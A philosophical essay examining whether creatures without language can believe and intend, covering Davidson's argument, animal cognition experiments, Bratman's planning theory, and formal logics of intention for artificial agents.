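Having an intention that can wait also makes it possible to go wrong in a particular way. Suppose someone wants to find a kitten in a dark room and believes that she can't find it without turning on the light. Can she intend to find the kitten and not intend to turn on the light? Stephen Finlay says that she can't. Marcus states this as a psychological law, which he gives in two versions:

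- In the unqualified version, which is Finlay's, nobody can intend an end without intending whatever they believe to be a necessary means to it.
- In the qualified version, which Marcus takes from Korsgaard, nobody can do this *unless they are being irrational*.

To support the qualified version, Marcus describes Alan, a graduate student who has spent ten years on his dissertation. A department has offered him his dream job on condition that he defends the dissertation the following semester, and he has to submit it in the morning. At three o'clock, in despair over the last changes, he empties a pot of coffee over his laptop, which he knows holds the only copy. Finlay would have to say that Alan had stopped wanting the job enough to intend to get it, or had stopped believing that he needed the laptop. Marcus finds it more plausible that Alan still had the aim but lost sight of it.

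He compares Alan with a professor who gets a message that school is closed for the day. The professor begins composing an angry note about how often this happens, but keeps packing the children's lunches. The professor believes both that the children are going to school and that they aren't, which is possible only because the professor doesn't have the two beliefs in mind at the same time.

Marcus answers the objection that the qualified version is empty, amounting only to the claim that people take the necessary means except when they don't. He contrasts it with the claim that an adult can't have fewer than 206 bones unless he has lost one or was born without it. Those exceptions explain how a man came to have fewer bones, but not how it is *possible* for an adult to have fewer. Rage and distraction do explain how Alan's failure is possible, because they stop him from seeing how his aim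 and his action are connected.

Seeing this connection clearly keeps people consistent. Suppose a traveller is going to St Louis when the airport and the roads are closed and the last train is about to leave. A friend tells him to go to St Louis but not to take the train. The traveller can't follow this advice, because he understands that he won't reach St Louis without taking the train. He grasps what Marcus calls the ontological instrumental law, that it is impossible to achieve an aim without taking the necessary means. This law is about the world, and nobody can break it. When people obey the psychological law, which is about minds, they do so because they grasp the law about the world.

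Marcus says, without argument, that cats don't grasp any such law. But they do obey the unqualified version of the psychological law. If a cat believes it has to slink to catch the bird, and it stops slinking, then it no longer intends to catch the bird. Its aim existed only in the stalking, so no aim remains for its behaviour to be inconsistent with. Only a rational creature can have an end apart from what it is doing, so only a rational creature can keep an end and fail to pursue it.

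This conclusion is surprising because it implies that only rational beings can be irrational in this way. Suppose a dog's ball has gone into a pond, and the dog runs up and down the bank, barking at the ball, but won't get in. Marcus allows that conflicting ends make animals waver, so he can say that the dog is wavering, but not that it intends to fetch the ball and fails, out of fear, to do what it knows it must. Yet we would probably describe a woman that way if she told her friends she was going to swim across a cold lake and then stood at its edge.

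The two cases may differ mainly in our evidence. The woman has told us what she intends, so when she stays on the bank we can compare her behaviour with her words. With the dog we have only the behaviour, and when that stops we have no reason to say that the intention continues, though it doesn't follow that the intention has stopped. Suppose that the dog, on its way to the ball, follows the smell of a rabbit for a minute and then goes back to looking for the ball where it fell. Either the sight of the pond gave the dog the aim again, or it had the aim all along. If it did, its intention didn't exist only in its behaviour, and Marcus would have to explain how a creature without language kept it.

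Marcus says that he hasn't explained the notion of understanding he relies on, and that its connection with language needs a robust defence. Davidson, who denied that creatures without language can have any thoughts, tried to give such a defence.

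## The argument that thought and intention require language

Davidson argued that a creature without language has no beliefs, and so no intentions either. He worked the argument out in two papers, "Thought and Talk" (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982). It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever acts intentionally has beliefs.
2. Whoever has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. Whoever has the concept of belief has a language.
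4. So a creature without a language never acts intentionally.

Premise 1 comes from Davidson's account of action, on which an action is intentional only if it makes sense given the agent's beliefs and desires. He used "having a language" to mean being able to speak and to understand other speakers. He saw no reason to say that every thought needs a sentence that can express it.

### The dog and the oak

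Davidson began with a story from the American philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a neighbour's cat toward an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't see this, runs to the oak, rears up against the trunk and barks into the branches. Malcolm thought we would be right to say that the dog thinks the cat went up that oak.

Davidson wasn't so sure that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. Does the dog think the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? Does it think the cat went up the same tree as last time? Such questions have answers when we ask them about a person. Ava, for example, believes that Hesperus is shining but not that Phosphorus is. Davidson found it hard to understand what the questions could mean about a dog.

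Davidson argued that even if we are only saying which tree the dog's thought is about, and not how the dog thinks of it, the dog must still think of it in *some* way. The dog can hardly think of it as a tree without many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. Davidson had no fixed list in mind, but he held that every belief gets its content from its place in a web of other beliefs, and that intentions, hopes and fears depend on the same web.

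The dog's behaviour can reveal more about how it thinks of the oak than Davidson allowed. If it would bark the same way at a telegraph pole, "tree" is too specific, and "the tall thing the cat went up" might be more accurate. That belief would be cruder than ours, but still a belief. It is also unclear how large the web of beliefs has to be, since a three-year-old who says that the cat is up the tree may never have heard that trees need water.

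Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), also points out a gap in the reasoning. Thoughts and sentences may both have definite contents, but to conclude that thoughts need sentences, one would also have to show that nothing else has definite contents. Even then, the sentences might belong to an inner code that the brain uses but nobody speaks, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed. Davidson granted that the dog and the web don't prove his case, and thought they suggested only that there can't be *much* thought without language.

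Davidson also considered the objection that we explain what dogs do by their beliefs and desires, and have no better way of explaining it. He compared this to someone who watches a heat-seeking missile and supposes that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. This person may be justified, given what he knows, but he is wrong, because the desire belonged to the missile's designers. The example resembles Aquinas's archer, and Davidson knew that it fits animals badly. Animals behave much more like us than missiles do, and we often have no better explanation of their behaviour. He therefore needed an independent reason for thinking that they have no beliefs.

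Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, proposes that Davidson never meant to deny that animals think. On this reading he was a sceptic who held only that we could never confirm that they do, because too many different sets of beliefs would fit a speechless creature's behaviour. Some of his remarks support this, including his statement in "Thought and Talk" that he had outlined "not an argument, but a proposal". But a note to *Rational Animals* is hard to read as mere scepticism. In it he recalls lecturing at least ten times under the title "Why Animals Can't Think", and says he holds in the paper, as he did in the lectures, that only creatures with language think.

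### Being surprised

Davidson used surprise to argue that believers need the concept of belief. A man thinks he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket, and finds no coin. To be surprised, he must be aware of the difference between what he believed and what he now believes; a change of belief alone isn't enough. He therefore has a belief about his earlier belief, namely that it was false. Davidson also thought that nobody can have a general stock of beliefs without being able to be surprised in this way. If he was right on both points, every believer has the concept of belief, and with it the idea of a world that doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

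The second point is the doubtful one. A dog that expects food in its bowl, finds it empty and goes to look in the kitchen has apparently replaced one belief with another. It is unclear why the dog must also be able to think about the belief it gave up.

Davidson was willing to look for surprise in behaviour. He discusses Arthur, whom the philosopher Donald Weiss imagined as a kind of superdog from another planet, living alone and without language. Arthur heats an unfamiliar metal and finds that he still can't hammer it into shape. He paces, sits motionless for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson agreed that if Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs and reflects on them. Since Arthur has no language, Davidson had to say that Arthur isn't surprised. Nothing in the story supports that conclusion, which follows only if having the concept of belief requires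 language.

Roskies replies with experiments on infants. The psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a toy, put it behind a screen, and then put a second toy behind the screen. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Other researchers have found a similar reaction in monkeys, which never learn to talk. Roskies concludes that surprise doesn't depend on language.

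Longer looking is limited evidence of surprise, however, because it might only mean that something in the infant's brain registers a mismatch, which a thermostat also does without being surprised. Roskies says that the infant must also trust its eyes over its expectation, but it could do that without having any thought about the expectation. Davidson could therefore deny that Wynn's infants were surprised in his sense. But if he demands more of surprise, it becomes less likely that every believer is capable of it.

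Experiments with chimpanzees come closer to what he asked for. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) report giving chimpanzees evidence about where a reward was, then evidence that it was somewhere else. The chimpanzees kept their first belief when the new evidence was weaker and changed it when the new evidence was stronger. In the last of the five experiments, which ScienceAlert describes, the researchers revealed that some of the evidence was misleading. They showed that an apparent piece of apple was only a picture on the perspex, or that a rock had made the rattle in the box. The chimpanzees then changed their minds more often. Schleihauf and her colleagues conclude that chimpanzees represent evidence and weigh it reflectively.

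*Animal rationality through higher-order reasons* (Niederl and Virányi, 2026) argues that the chimpanzees need not have been thinking about evidence. Suppose Amy tells you that it's raining. If you look out and see that it's dry, you have better evidence about the weather and needn't think about Amy at all. If you learn instead that Amy is unreliable, you know nothing new about the weather, but you have a reason to trust her report less. Only the second case requires a thought about evidence. Niederl and Virányi argue that the chimpanzees were in something like the first case, because a chimpanzee that sees a rock in the box knows what is there and needn't think about the rattle.

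Another proposed experiment lets an animal fetch food through either a clear tunnel or an opaque one, where the opaque tunnel is better only when a competitor is watching. The animal first learns about the food, the tunnels and the competitor separately. If it picks the opaque tunnel the first time it meets all three together, it can't be repeating a rule it learned in training. This would be good evidence that an animal can respond to the way one fact changes the importance of another, though it might do so without having any idea of its own beliefs.

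### Knowing that someone else is wrong

Psychologists usually test whether a child has the concept of belief by checking whether the child understands that another person is mistaken. In the classic test, the child watches someone put an object away and leave, then sees it moved while that person is gone. The child is then asked where the person will look for it. Children generally begin to answer correctly at about four.

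Roskies argues that children pass this test too late for Davidson's view to hold. Children of two and three can't yet pass it, but they say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it would be absurd to deny that they believe what they say. So if having the concept of belief means being able to pass this test, people can have beliefs without having that concept.

Perhaps the test is too hard, since a child has to follow a story and a question, and resist pointing to where the object really is. The psychologists Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon therefore tried a test without questions. Fifteen-month-olds watched a woman hide a toy in one of two boxes, and the toy then moved to the other box without her seeing. The infants looked longer when she reached into the box where the toy now was, as if they had expected her to act on her false belief. Attempts to repeat findings of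 this kind have had mixed results. But if infants with hardly any words do understand false belief, then the concept of belief doesn't require language. Davidson's argument therefore loses a premise whether children acquire the concept at four years or at fifteen months.

Hurley's *Making sense of animals* describes a test that works for both children and chimpanzees. One person hides a reward in one of two boxes while a helper watches. The subject can't see which box holds the reward, but learns to choose the one the helper indicates. In the critical trials, the helper leaves, the hider swaps the boxes while the subject watches, and the helper returns and indicates the wrong box. Children under four generally followed the helper's mistaken advice, while children over five generally chose the other box. The chimpanzees kept following the helper's advice.

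Chimpanzees did better when they had to compete. When a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee were after the same food, the subordinate more often went for food that the dominant hadn't seen anyone hide or move. Hurley suggests that chimpanzees may understand what others have seen when competing with them for food, but not when someone is helping them find it. This would still fall short of understanding false belief, because knowing that a rival hasn't seen the food is different from knowing that the rival believes something untrue about it.

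In 2016, after Roskies wrote, Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and their colleagues tracked apes' eyes as they watched films. In one film, a man sees someone in an ape suit hide in one of two haystacks. While the man is away, the person in the suit moves to the other haystack, then runs off. When the man came back to search, the apes tended to look first at the haystack where he had last seen the person hide. They may have understood that he had a false belief, or they may have known only that people search where they last saw something, which would be enough to predict where he would search.

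A creature might also have the concept of belief in a weaker sense. It might understand that others represent the world, and explain their behavior by how they represent it, without yet understanding that beliefs can be false. Roskies admits that there is no compelling evidence that animals can do this, so Davidson could be right that this ability requires language. But Davidson didn't show that a creature has to understand other minds in this way before it can believe anything itself. A creature can have beliefs about beliefs only if there are already beliefs for them to be about, so we would expect ordinary beliefs to come first.

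Roskies thinks the argument is persuasive because "concept of belief" changes its meaning halfway through. A believer plausibly must have some sense that things may not be as it takes them to be, and a full theory of other people's beliefs plausibly requires language. But these are different abilities, so the conclusion doesn't follow when the argument combines them. She finds that at least one premise is false or unsupported if the term keeps one meaning throughout.

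### How a creature learns that it can be mistaken

Davidson tried to connect the concept of belief with language through an analogy with measuring distance. Someone fixed to one spot can see in which direction things lie, but not how far away they are. If he can move, he can sight the same thing from two places and work out the distance. Davidson thought that we get the idea of an objective world by a similar triangulation, in which two people connected by language each respond to the same thing and to the other's response to it.

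Murphy, in the teaching notes *Donald Davidson*, illustrates this with two monkeys that scream and climb a tree whenever they see a lion. One day, in poor light, one of them responds to a lion as though it were a gazelle. The other monkey can then observe a wrong response. A monkey on its own might make the same mistake and suffer for it, but on Davidson's view it could never think that it had made one.

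The example is a good one, but the monkeys can do all this without talking, so it also shows a flaw in the argument. Roskies likewise objects that triangulation seems to require interaction, not speech. She adds that a companion can help a creature only if the creature already sees it as part of an external world, and so already has some idea of such a world. Montminy, in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, argues that Davidson's reasons show at best that a thinker must be *capable* of triangulating, and a creature that has always lived alone might be.

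Davidson admitted that he didn't know how to show that language is the only way to arrive at the difference between belief and truth, but he had no idea what another way would be. Hurley's account of perception offers one. When an animal turns its head to the right, a stationary object should swing to the left of its view. If the object stays in the middle, it is moving. The animal thus keeps track of what depends on its own movement and what doesn't, and it encounters resistance when it tries to control what it perceives. Hurley thinks our sense of a world independent of us rests mainly on this resistance. A cat that leaps at a bird and misses can encounter it without a companion.

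### Reasons without reflection

Several philosophers think Davidson asks too much of an agent. Hans-Johann Glock holds that animals have only simple thoughts but still act intentionally and for reasons. On his account, which Niederl (2021) sets out in *Practical Animal Reasoning*, a creature can act only if it can respond to the same stimulus in different ways, as a dog does when it learns not to attack strangers. It also needs separate beliefs and desires, which Millikan's frog doesn't have. A pig that looks for a mud puddle when, and only when, it wants to wallow seems to have both.

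Glock then argues that reasons are facts and not states of mind. The reason for taking an umbrella is that it's raining, not that one believes it is. So an agent can be aware of its reasons just by being aware of its surroundings, and never has to think about its own beliefs. This undercuts Davidson's demand very neatly, if we accept the account of reasons. (It has a known difficulty with mistakes, since the cat in the oak is no fact at all. Glock says that the dog acts on a potential fact.)

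An opponent can object that acting in the light of a reason requires the ability to reflect on it *as* a reason, and that this takes language. Glock concedes that such reflection takes language, but replies that nobody could develop the ability to reflect on their reasons unless they already had some. That seems right, though an opponent could still say that the creature had only causes beforehand, and that these became reasons when it learned to reflect on them. Niederl goes further and argues that some animals can grasp reasons as reasons without words.

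Hurley accepts more of Davidson's view. She agrees that an animal's perceptions and intentions must combine to guide what it does, so that it uses different means to the same end when it sees a different situation, and that the animal must be able to make mistakes. But she denies that it must be able to carry its reasoning from one subject to another. A monkey that has seen A dominate B and B dominate C may treat A as dominant over C, but be unable to draw the same sort of inference about which of three trees has the most fruit. Hurley calls abilities limited in this way "islands of practical rationality".

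Her best example is Sheba, a chimpanzee who worked with the psychologist Sarah Boysen. Sheba chose between two dishes of candies, but another chimpanzee got the dish she chose and she got the other. She kept choosing the dish with more candies, so she kept getting fewer. Boysen had already taught her the numerals 1 to 4. When Boysen replaced the candies in the dishes with numerals, Sheba immediately began choosing the smaller number, and so got more candies. When the candies came back, she went back to choosing the larger amount.

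Even when she saw the candies, Sheba may have had a reason and known what to do but been unable to stop herself, like the man on a diet. Hurley prefers her own explanation because most of the chimpanzees in a later version did as well with one numeral and one dish of candies as with two numerals, even though real candies should have been particularly tempting next to a numeral. On either explanation, Sheba pursued her end sensibly in one setting and not in the other, and we would be reluctant to say that she had no end in either setting.

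The possibility of error is more difficult for Hurley. If a thermostat heats a room to the wrong temperature, nothing in the thermostat makes this a failure at one goal rather than a success at another. She thinks an animal can make mistakes because it controls what it does in a more complex way and because evolution has given its abilities functions. But a function isn't always the animal's end, as the dog with the chocolate showed. Hurley admits she has no conclusive argument, and points out that philosophers have the same trouble explaining why a person's act is a mistake in following one rule and not a correct application of another.

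Fred Dretske and Helen Steward ask for less still. Dretske's test is whether the content of an animal's inner states explains what it does. A bird that has been sick after eating a monarch butterfly leaves similar butterflies alone because of what it has learned about how they look. Steward counts an animal as an agent if it can perceive, want and try to do things, and if it can itself settle how its body moves. Neither requires the animal to know that it has beliefs. A defender of Davidson may say that Dretske and Steward are describing something less than intentional action, but would then have to say what is missing from the cat's pursuit of the bird, other than the concept of belief.

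### Intention as belief about what one is doing

Another argument reaches a similar conclusion without relying on surprise. Velleman and Setiya hold that intending to do something involves believing that one is doing it or will do it. Philosophers call such views cognitivist. They fit the way we speak, since "I'm going to buy milk" can express both an intention and a belief. They would also explain the practical knowledge that Anscombe described. On Velleman's view, a woman's expectation that she will go to the shop helps cause her to go.

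If this is correct, a cat intends to catch a bird only if it believes something like "I am catching this bird". That belief is about the cat and about an action, so the cat seems to need a concept of itself and a concept of acting. People doubt that a creature could have concepts of this sort without words, though it doesn't follow from the argument so far that the cat needs words.

A cognitivist might avoid this result by requiring less than a concept of self. Hurley's animal, which expects the object to swing left when it turns its head right, uses information about itself, but it needn't have any general idea of selves or be able to think of another animal as one. Similarly, a cat in mid-leap may expect to land on the bird, and its expectation may depend on its own leap, without the cat having a thought we could properly report with the word "I". Whether this counts as *believing* that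 it is catching the bird depends partly on how strictly we use "believe". A cognitivist who uses the word strictly enough to exclude the cat also risks excluding a baby reaching for a spoon.

Non-cognitivists deny that intending to do something requires believing that one is doing it or will do it. The man making ten carbon copies intended to make them but doubted that he was succeeding. The American philosopher Michael Bratman gives an example about the future. He intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home, but he knows that once he is on his bicycle he tends to go into automatic pilot and may ride straight past. He has the intention but doesn't believe that he will stop. A cognitivist can answer that he believes he will stop if he remembers, or that he only half intends to. The first reply is fair, but it turns a simple intention into a rather elaborate belief, and the second doesn't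 sound true of someone who fully intends to stop.

If the non-cognitivists are right, intending still requires a state that directs what the agent does. But a cat stalking a bird plausibly has such a state, and an agent doesn't obviously need a concept of itself to have one.

### Next Tuesday and never again

Davidson's argument is stronger for particular thoughts than for thought in general. As he said, it would be absurd to try to find out without language whether someone believes that there is a largest prime number. Wittgenstein remarked that we can say a dog expects its master to beat it, but not that it expects him to beat it *tomorrow*. It is hard to see what the dog could do today to show that it expected the beating tomorrow rather than the day after.

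Some intentions depend on language. To intend to visit the dentist next Tuesday, a woman has to single out one day from the others, and she does this with the names of the days and a way of counting them. General intentions are similar. A man's resolution never to smoke again covers cigarettes he will never see, and he breaks it if he smokes even one, whether or not he enjoys it. A cat that has burned its paw on a stove may avoid stoves for the rest of its life, but if it jumps back on one, it has not broken a resolution.

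Intending to do something on Tuesday takes a particular set of signs and the practice of using it, not just language in general. A two-year-old can ask for the green monkey but has no idea when Tuesday is, and people who spoke fluently before there were weeks couldn't have intended anything for that day either. Sheba's numerals did something similar on a small scale, since four numerals and no grammar were enough to let her get the larger share of the candies.

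## Intention as commitment to a plan

A woman who intends to see the dentist next Tuesday needs the names of the days to pick out the date, but her intention also has effects before Tuesday. She arranges to leave work early, turns down a lunch across town, and doesn't ask herself every morning whether to go. Bratman based his planning theory on effects like these in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). On this theory, an intention is a commitment that settles what to do and shapes later reasoning.

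He argued that an intention controls conduct. When Tuesday arrives, the woman will go unless something stops her or she changes her mind, whereas a desire to go would be only one influence among several. Her intention also resists reconsideration, so she won't reopen the matter unless she learns something important. Because she intends to go, she has to work out the means, such as how to get there by three o'clock. Her intention also rules out incompatible options, which is why she could refuse the lunch without weighing it against the dentist.

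Even her strongest desire need not do any of this. She might want to see the dentist more than anything else that afternoon and still be undecided, and it would then be too early to ask her manager for the time off.

To separate intending from predicting, Bratman imagined two men planning air raids. Both expect to kill the children in a school. One means to kill them, in order to terrorise the enemy, while the other is bombing the munitions plant next door. The first man has to find out when the school is full. If he is also thinking of moving some troops, and learns that this would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, he has to give up the troop movement. The second man predicts the deaths just as confidently, but he doesn't look for ways to bring them about, and he is free to move the troops. (Whether he is any less to blame is another matter.)

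### Two equally good shops

Suppose the woman wants milk, and two shops sell the same milk at the same price, equally far from her door in opposite directions. She doesn't want to go to one more than the other, and she doesn't think either would be better. Then she decides to go to the left-hand shop. Bratman's own example was a choice between two bookshops.

Now that she has decided on the left-hand shop, she can pick up a letter to post on that road and tell her son where to meet her. If someone mentions that the other shop has slightly better bread, she will probably keep walking. Her decision has these effects even though it hasn't made the left-hand shop more attractive and needn't have changed her opinion of either shop.

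The example is awkward for Davidson's later view that an intention is an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable. If "desirable" means more desirable than any alternative, the woman can't intend to go to either shop. If it means no less desirable than any alternative, she judges going to each shop desirable, and so intends to go to both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on intention, Bratman thought it would be irrational for her to intend both when she knows she can't do both.

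Eugene Chislenko defends Davidson by suggesting that a person in this position can drift, without intending to, until one option stands out. That might save the donkey in the old story, which starves between two identical bales of hay, since a step toward either bale would make it the nearer one. But some options, such as a job in a hospital and a job in an orchestra, are so different that neither is better and they aren't exactly equal either. A slightly higher salary at the hospital wouldn't settle which job is better, yet people do choose between such jobs.

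A cat halfway between two birds will also go after one of them. Chislenko's explanation fits this case well, because a small movement toward one bird brings the cat closer to it and makes that bird more tempting. To conclude that the cat had decided on a bird, we would want to see it keep after that bird when the other became a little more tempting.

Bratman argued that we do better in the long run if we usually stick to a plan even when it no longer looks like the best one. We often have to act when there is no time to think, or when temptation would distort our thinking. Long projects also depend on what we will do later, and other people need to know what to expect of us. He denied that an intention works by adding a reason to do what one intends. If it did, a foolish decision could create a reason in its own favour, and that reason could be enough to justify carrying it out.

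Critics reply that this is like defending a rule by its good results and then following it when breaking it would be better. The objection is serious for Bratman's account of why planning is rational, but less serious for his account of what an intention is. The latter describes what an intention does in the person who has it, which includes disposing them to keep it. A creature might have such a state even if nobody could sensibly criticise it for changing its mind.

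### From purposive creatures to planners

In "Valuing and the Will" (2000), Bratman borrowed a method from the philosopher Paul Grice. He imagined designing a series of increasingly complex creatures and asked what each new ability adds. The series isn't meant as a history of evolution.

The simplest creature has beliefs and desires, and acts on whichever desire is strongest at the moment. This makes it purposive and more sophisticated than Millikan's frog, which has no separate beliefs and desires. A more reflective creature's desires respond to what it knows about satisfying them. It may stop wanting some berries, for example, once it considers the thorns. But even this creature does not decide in advance what it will do.

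A planning creature has limited time to think, and what it should do now often depends on what it will do later, so it commits itself to plans. These plans are partial. For example, a woman can decide on Sunday to buy milk on Monday and wait until Monday to decide how to get to the shop. More complex creatures in the series also consider how they would later feel about giving in to a passing temptation. The most complex have policies about their own desires, like a man who refuses to let a wish for revenge count when he decides what to do.

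A cat hunting a bird could be one of the earlier creatures and might still be acting intentionally. Bratman allowed that people sometimes act intentionally without a plan. If someone unexpectedly throws you a ball and you catch it, you probably hadn't settled on catching it.

Bratman also thought that a person can aim at something without intending it. A man plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. He knows that the games are linked so that he can't hit both targets. Trying for both makes sense because it gives him a better chance of hitting one. But if he intended to hit each target, his intentions would be inconsistent with what he knows. So Bratman concluded that the man doesn't intend to hit either target, although a "guiding desire" to hit each one directs the hand aiming at it.

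"Guiding desire" describes very well what a stalking cat seems to have. But Hugh McCann complained that Bratman was multiplying states that resemble intention and giving "with the intention of hitting the target" two meanings. One could instead say that the man has both intentions, and that intentions usually ought to be consistent. This would also simplify the cat's case, because the cat would intend to catch the bird without having a plan. If we follow Bratman, we should say that the cat lacks one kind of commitment, not everything people have when they act on purpose.

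Of the four roles, controlling conduct doesn't require language, since a cat corrects its path as the bird moves. Resisting reconsideration takes memory and some control over attention, because the creature has to remember what it settled on and keep pursuing it while other things look attractive. Persistence alone isn't enough, since a fly that keeps butting a window isn't sticking to a plan. A creature with a plan should stop when it has what it was after or finds that it can't get it, and noticing either doesn't seem to require language.

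A creature can have a problem about means only if it has the kind of separate end that Millikan's frog lacks and some way of trying out steps before taking them. People often try out steps in words, but someone who wonders whether a sofa will go round the corner of the stairs is more likely to picture moving it.

Ruling out incompatible options is the hardest role to fill without language. A cat chasing one bird may ignore a second bird, but it may also ignore food and the sound of its name. The woman is more selective, since her plan to buy milk allows her to post a letter on the way but rules out a swim if the pool and the shop close at the same time. To do this, she has to see whether two courses of action are compatible. A creature with a good mental map might see that it can't go to both the river and the barn before dark. But to see that the lunch and the dentist appointment clash because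 both are next Tuesday, it would need a way of marking days. So the role may not require language, though a planner certainly needs something like it to plan very far ahead.

### Choice with commitment

Computer scientists took up Bratman's ideas because they wanted artificial agents that would plan ahead without reconsidering everything at each step. In *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) tried to state exactly when an agent may drop a goal. They took belief and choice as given and defined intention in terms of them. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate the definitions, writing CHOOSE where Cohen and Levesque wrote GOAL. The symbols are these:

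- (BEL x p): agent x believes p, meaning that p is true in every possible course of events that fits x's beliefs.
- (CHOOSE x p): p is true in every possible course of events that fits what x has chosen. All of these must also fit x's beliefs.
- ¬, ∧ and ∨: "not", "and" and "or".
- □p: p is true from now on.
- (LATER p): p isn't true now but will be at some time.
- (BEFORE q r): if r ever comes true, q comes true first.

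A persistent goal is then:

(P-GOAL x p) ≡ (CHOOSE x (LATER p)) ∧ (BEL x ¬p) ∧ [BEFORE ((BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p)) ¬(CHOOSE x (LATER p))]

Let p be "there is milk in the house". The first part requires the woman to have chosen that there will be milk later, and the second requires her to believe there isn't any yet. The part in square brackets is the commitment, which is that she won't drop this choice until she believes either that there is milk or that there never will be.

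If the woman gives up the idea of pancakes, she should be able to stay at home, even though she still has no milk and could easily get some. Cohen and Levesque therefore added a version in which the goal depends on a reason, and the agent may also drop the goal if it stops believing that the reason holds.

An intention to perform an action is a persistent goal of a special kind:

(INTEND₁ x a) ≡ (P-GOAL x (DONE x (BEL x (HAPPENS a))?; a))

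Here *a* is an action, HAPPENS means the action happens next, and DONE means it has just happened. A question mark after a condition means the condition must hold at that point, and a semicolon means "and then". So *x* is committed to having done *a* immediately after believing that it was about to do *a*. This excludes doing it by accident. It also means that a cat can intend to pounce only if it can have a belief about its own next action, as the cognitivists required.

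Intending a result, such as having milk in the house, takes a longer formula, which is easier to read in parts. The symbol ∃ means "there is some", and e and e′ are sequences of events in which x is the agent. Two conditions, B and C, must hold just before the agent acts:

- B is (BEL x ∃e′ (HAPPENS x e′; p?)). The agent believes that something it is about to do, e′, will bring about p.
- C is ¬(CHOOSE x ¬(HAPPENS x e; p?)). What the agent has chosen doesn't exclude reaching p by way of e.

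The whole definition is then:

(INTEND₂ x p) ≡ (P-GOAL x ∃e (DONE x [B ∧ C]?; e; p?))

The agent is committed to having done something, e, that brings about p, with B and C both true just before it does e. It doesn't have to know every detail of e.

Condition C deals with a case invented by Roderick Chisholm. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The thought agitates him so much that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis has brought about the result he wanted, but not by anything he had accepted as a way of killing his uncle, so he hasn't carried out his intention.

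Munindar Singh found odd consequences in the theory. It implies that an agent can't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, because a persistent goal must be something the agent believes isn't yet true, and after ringing a bell the agent believes it has just done so. Creel and colleagues answer that people intend actions for their results. Someone who rings an alarm again wants to warn whoever is in earshot now, and a lumberjack wants each stroke to make a deeper cut. Singh also showed that, under the theory's assumptions, an agent's goal could be certain to come true even if the agent never acted on it. To deal with this, Creel and colleagues add the assumption that agents don't put things off for ever.

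Side effects are a deeper problem. The woman expects her filling to hurt. Since everything she has chosen must fit her beliefs, she has in a weak sense chosen the pain. If the dentist offers an injection that prevents it, she stops choosing the pain but still chooses the filling, which shows that she wasn't committed to the pain. But if she never learns of the injection and expects the pain until she feels it, the pain also seems to satisfy the definition of a persistent goal. Creel and his co-authors acknowledge that both the original theory and their own leave part of this problem unsolved.

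In this logic, agents also believe every logical consequence of what they believe, which nobody does. This matters less if we take the logic as a specification for machines, which was its intended use according to Creel's thesis (2005). Engineers built on it for industrial robots and teams of software agents. In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) extended it to groups whose members must care about the state of the whole effort. Nothing in the formulas requires the agent to speak. But they assume an agent that has beliefs and makes choices, so we can't use them to decide whether a cat is such an agent.

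### The lever and the bell

We can separate an intended result from a side effect by asking what the agent would do if it were going to get the result anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) made this idea precise in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They assume an agent gives each possible result a value and a probability and chooses the act with the highest expected value.

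Suppose a rat can press a lever or leave it alone. Pressing takes effort worth −1, brings food worth 10, and rings a bell worth 0. Leaving the lever alone is worth 0. The rat presses, since 10 − 1 = 9 is better than 0. To find out what it intends, we make the food, the bell, or both happen whatever the rat does, and compare the values of the two acts again.

| Guaranteed result | Pressing | Not pressing |
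|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 0 |
| Food | 9 | 10 |
| Bell | 9 | 0 |
| Food and bell | 9 | 10 |

If the food is guaranteed, not pressing becomes the better choice, so the rat was pressing to get the food. If only the bell is guaranteed, pressing is still far better, so the rat doesn't intend to ring the bell. Not pressing is also better when both are guaranteed, but guaranteeing the food alone is enough to make it better. The definition therefore counts only the smallest sets of results that, when guaranteed, make an alternative at least as good as the action taken.

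It needs sets because an agent can have several aims at once. Suppose that pressing also brings water worth 10, for a total of 19. Guaranteeing only the food or only the water makes not pressing worth 10, but guaranteeing both makes it worth 20. Neither can be removed from this set, so the rat intends both.

In general, an agent that does *a* intends to affect a set of results *O* if there is a set *O′*, containing *O*, that meets two conditions:

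- If *O′* were fixed as *a* would leave it, some alternative to *a* would have at least as high an expected value as *a*.
- No smaller part of *O′* would be enough for this.

To intend a *particular* result, such as a patient's survival, the agent must also think it possible and value it at least as highly as the other possible results. A surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death, because the surgeon valued survival more.

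Whoever applies the definition has to choose the "reference set" of alternatives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If we compare this with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If we compare it with another job that pays the same but would please his parents instead, he intends only to impress her. This seems reasonable, because people give different reasons depending on what they think the alternative was.

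The example of the two shops is harder to handle. If the woman goes left and the reference set includes going right, then one alternative is as good as what she did even before we guarantee anything. The smallest sufficient set is therefore empty, and on this account she doesn't intend to get milk. We can avoid this result by comparing her walk only with staying at home, but we would choose that comparison because we already know that she went out for milk.

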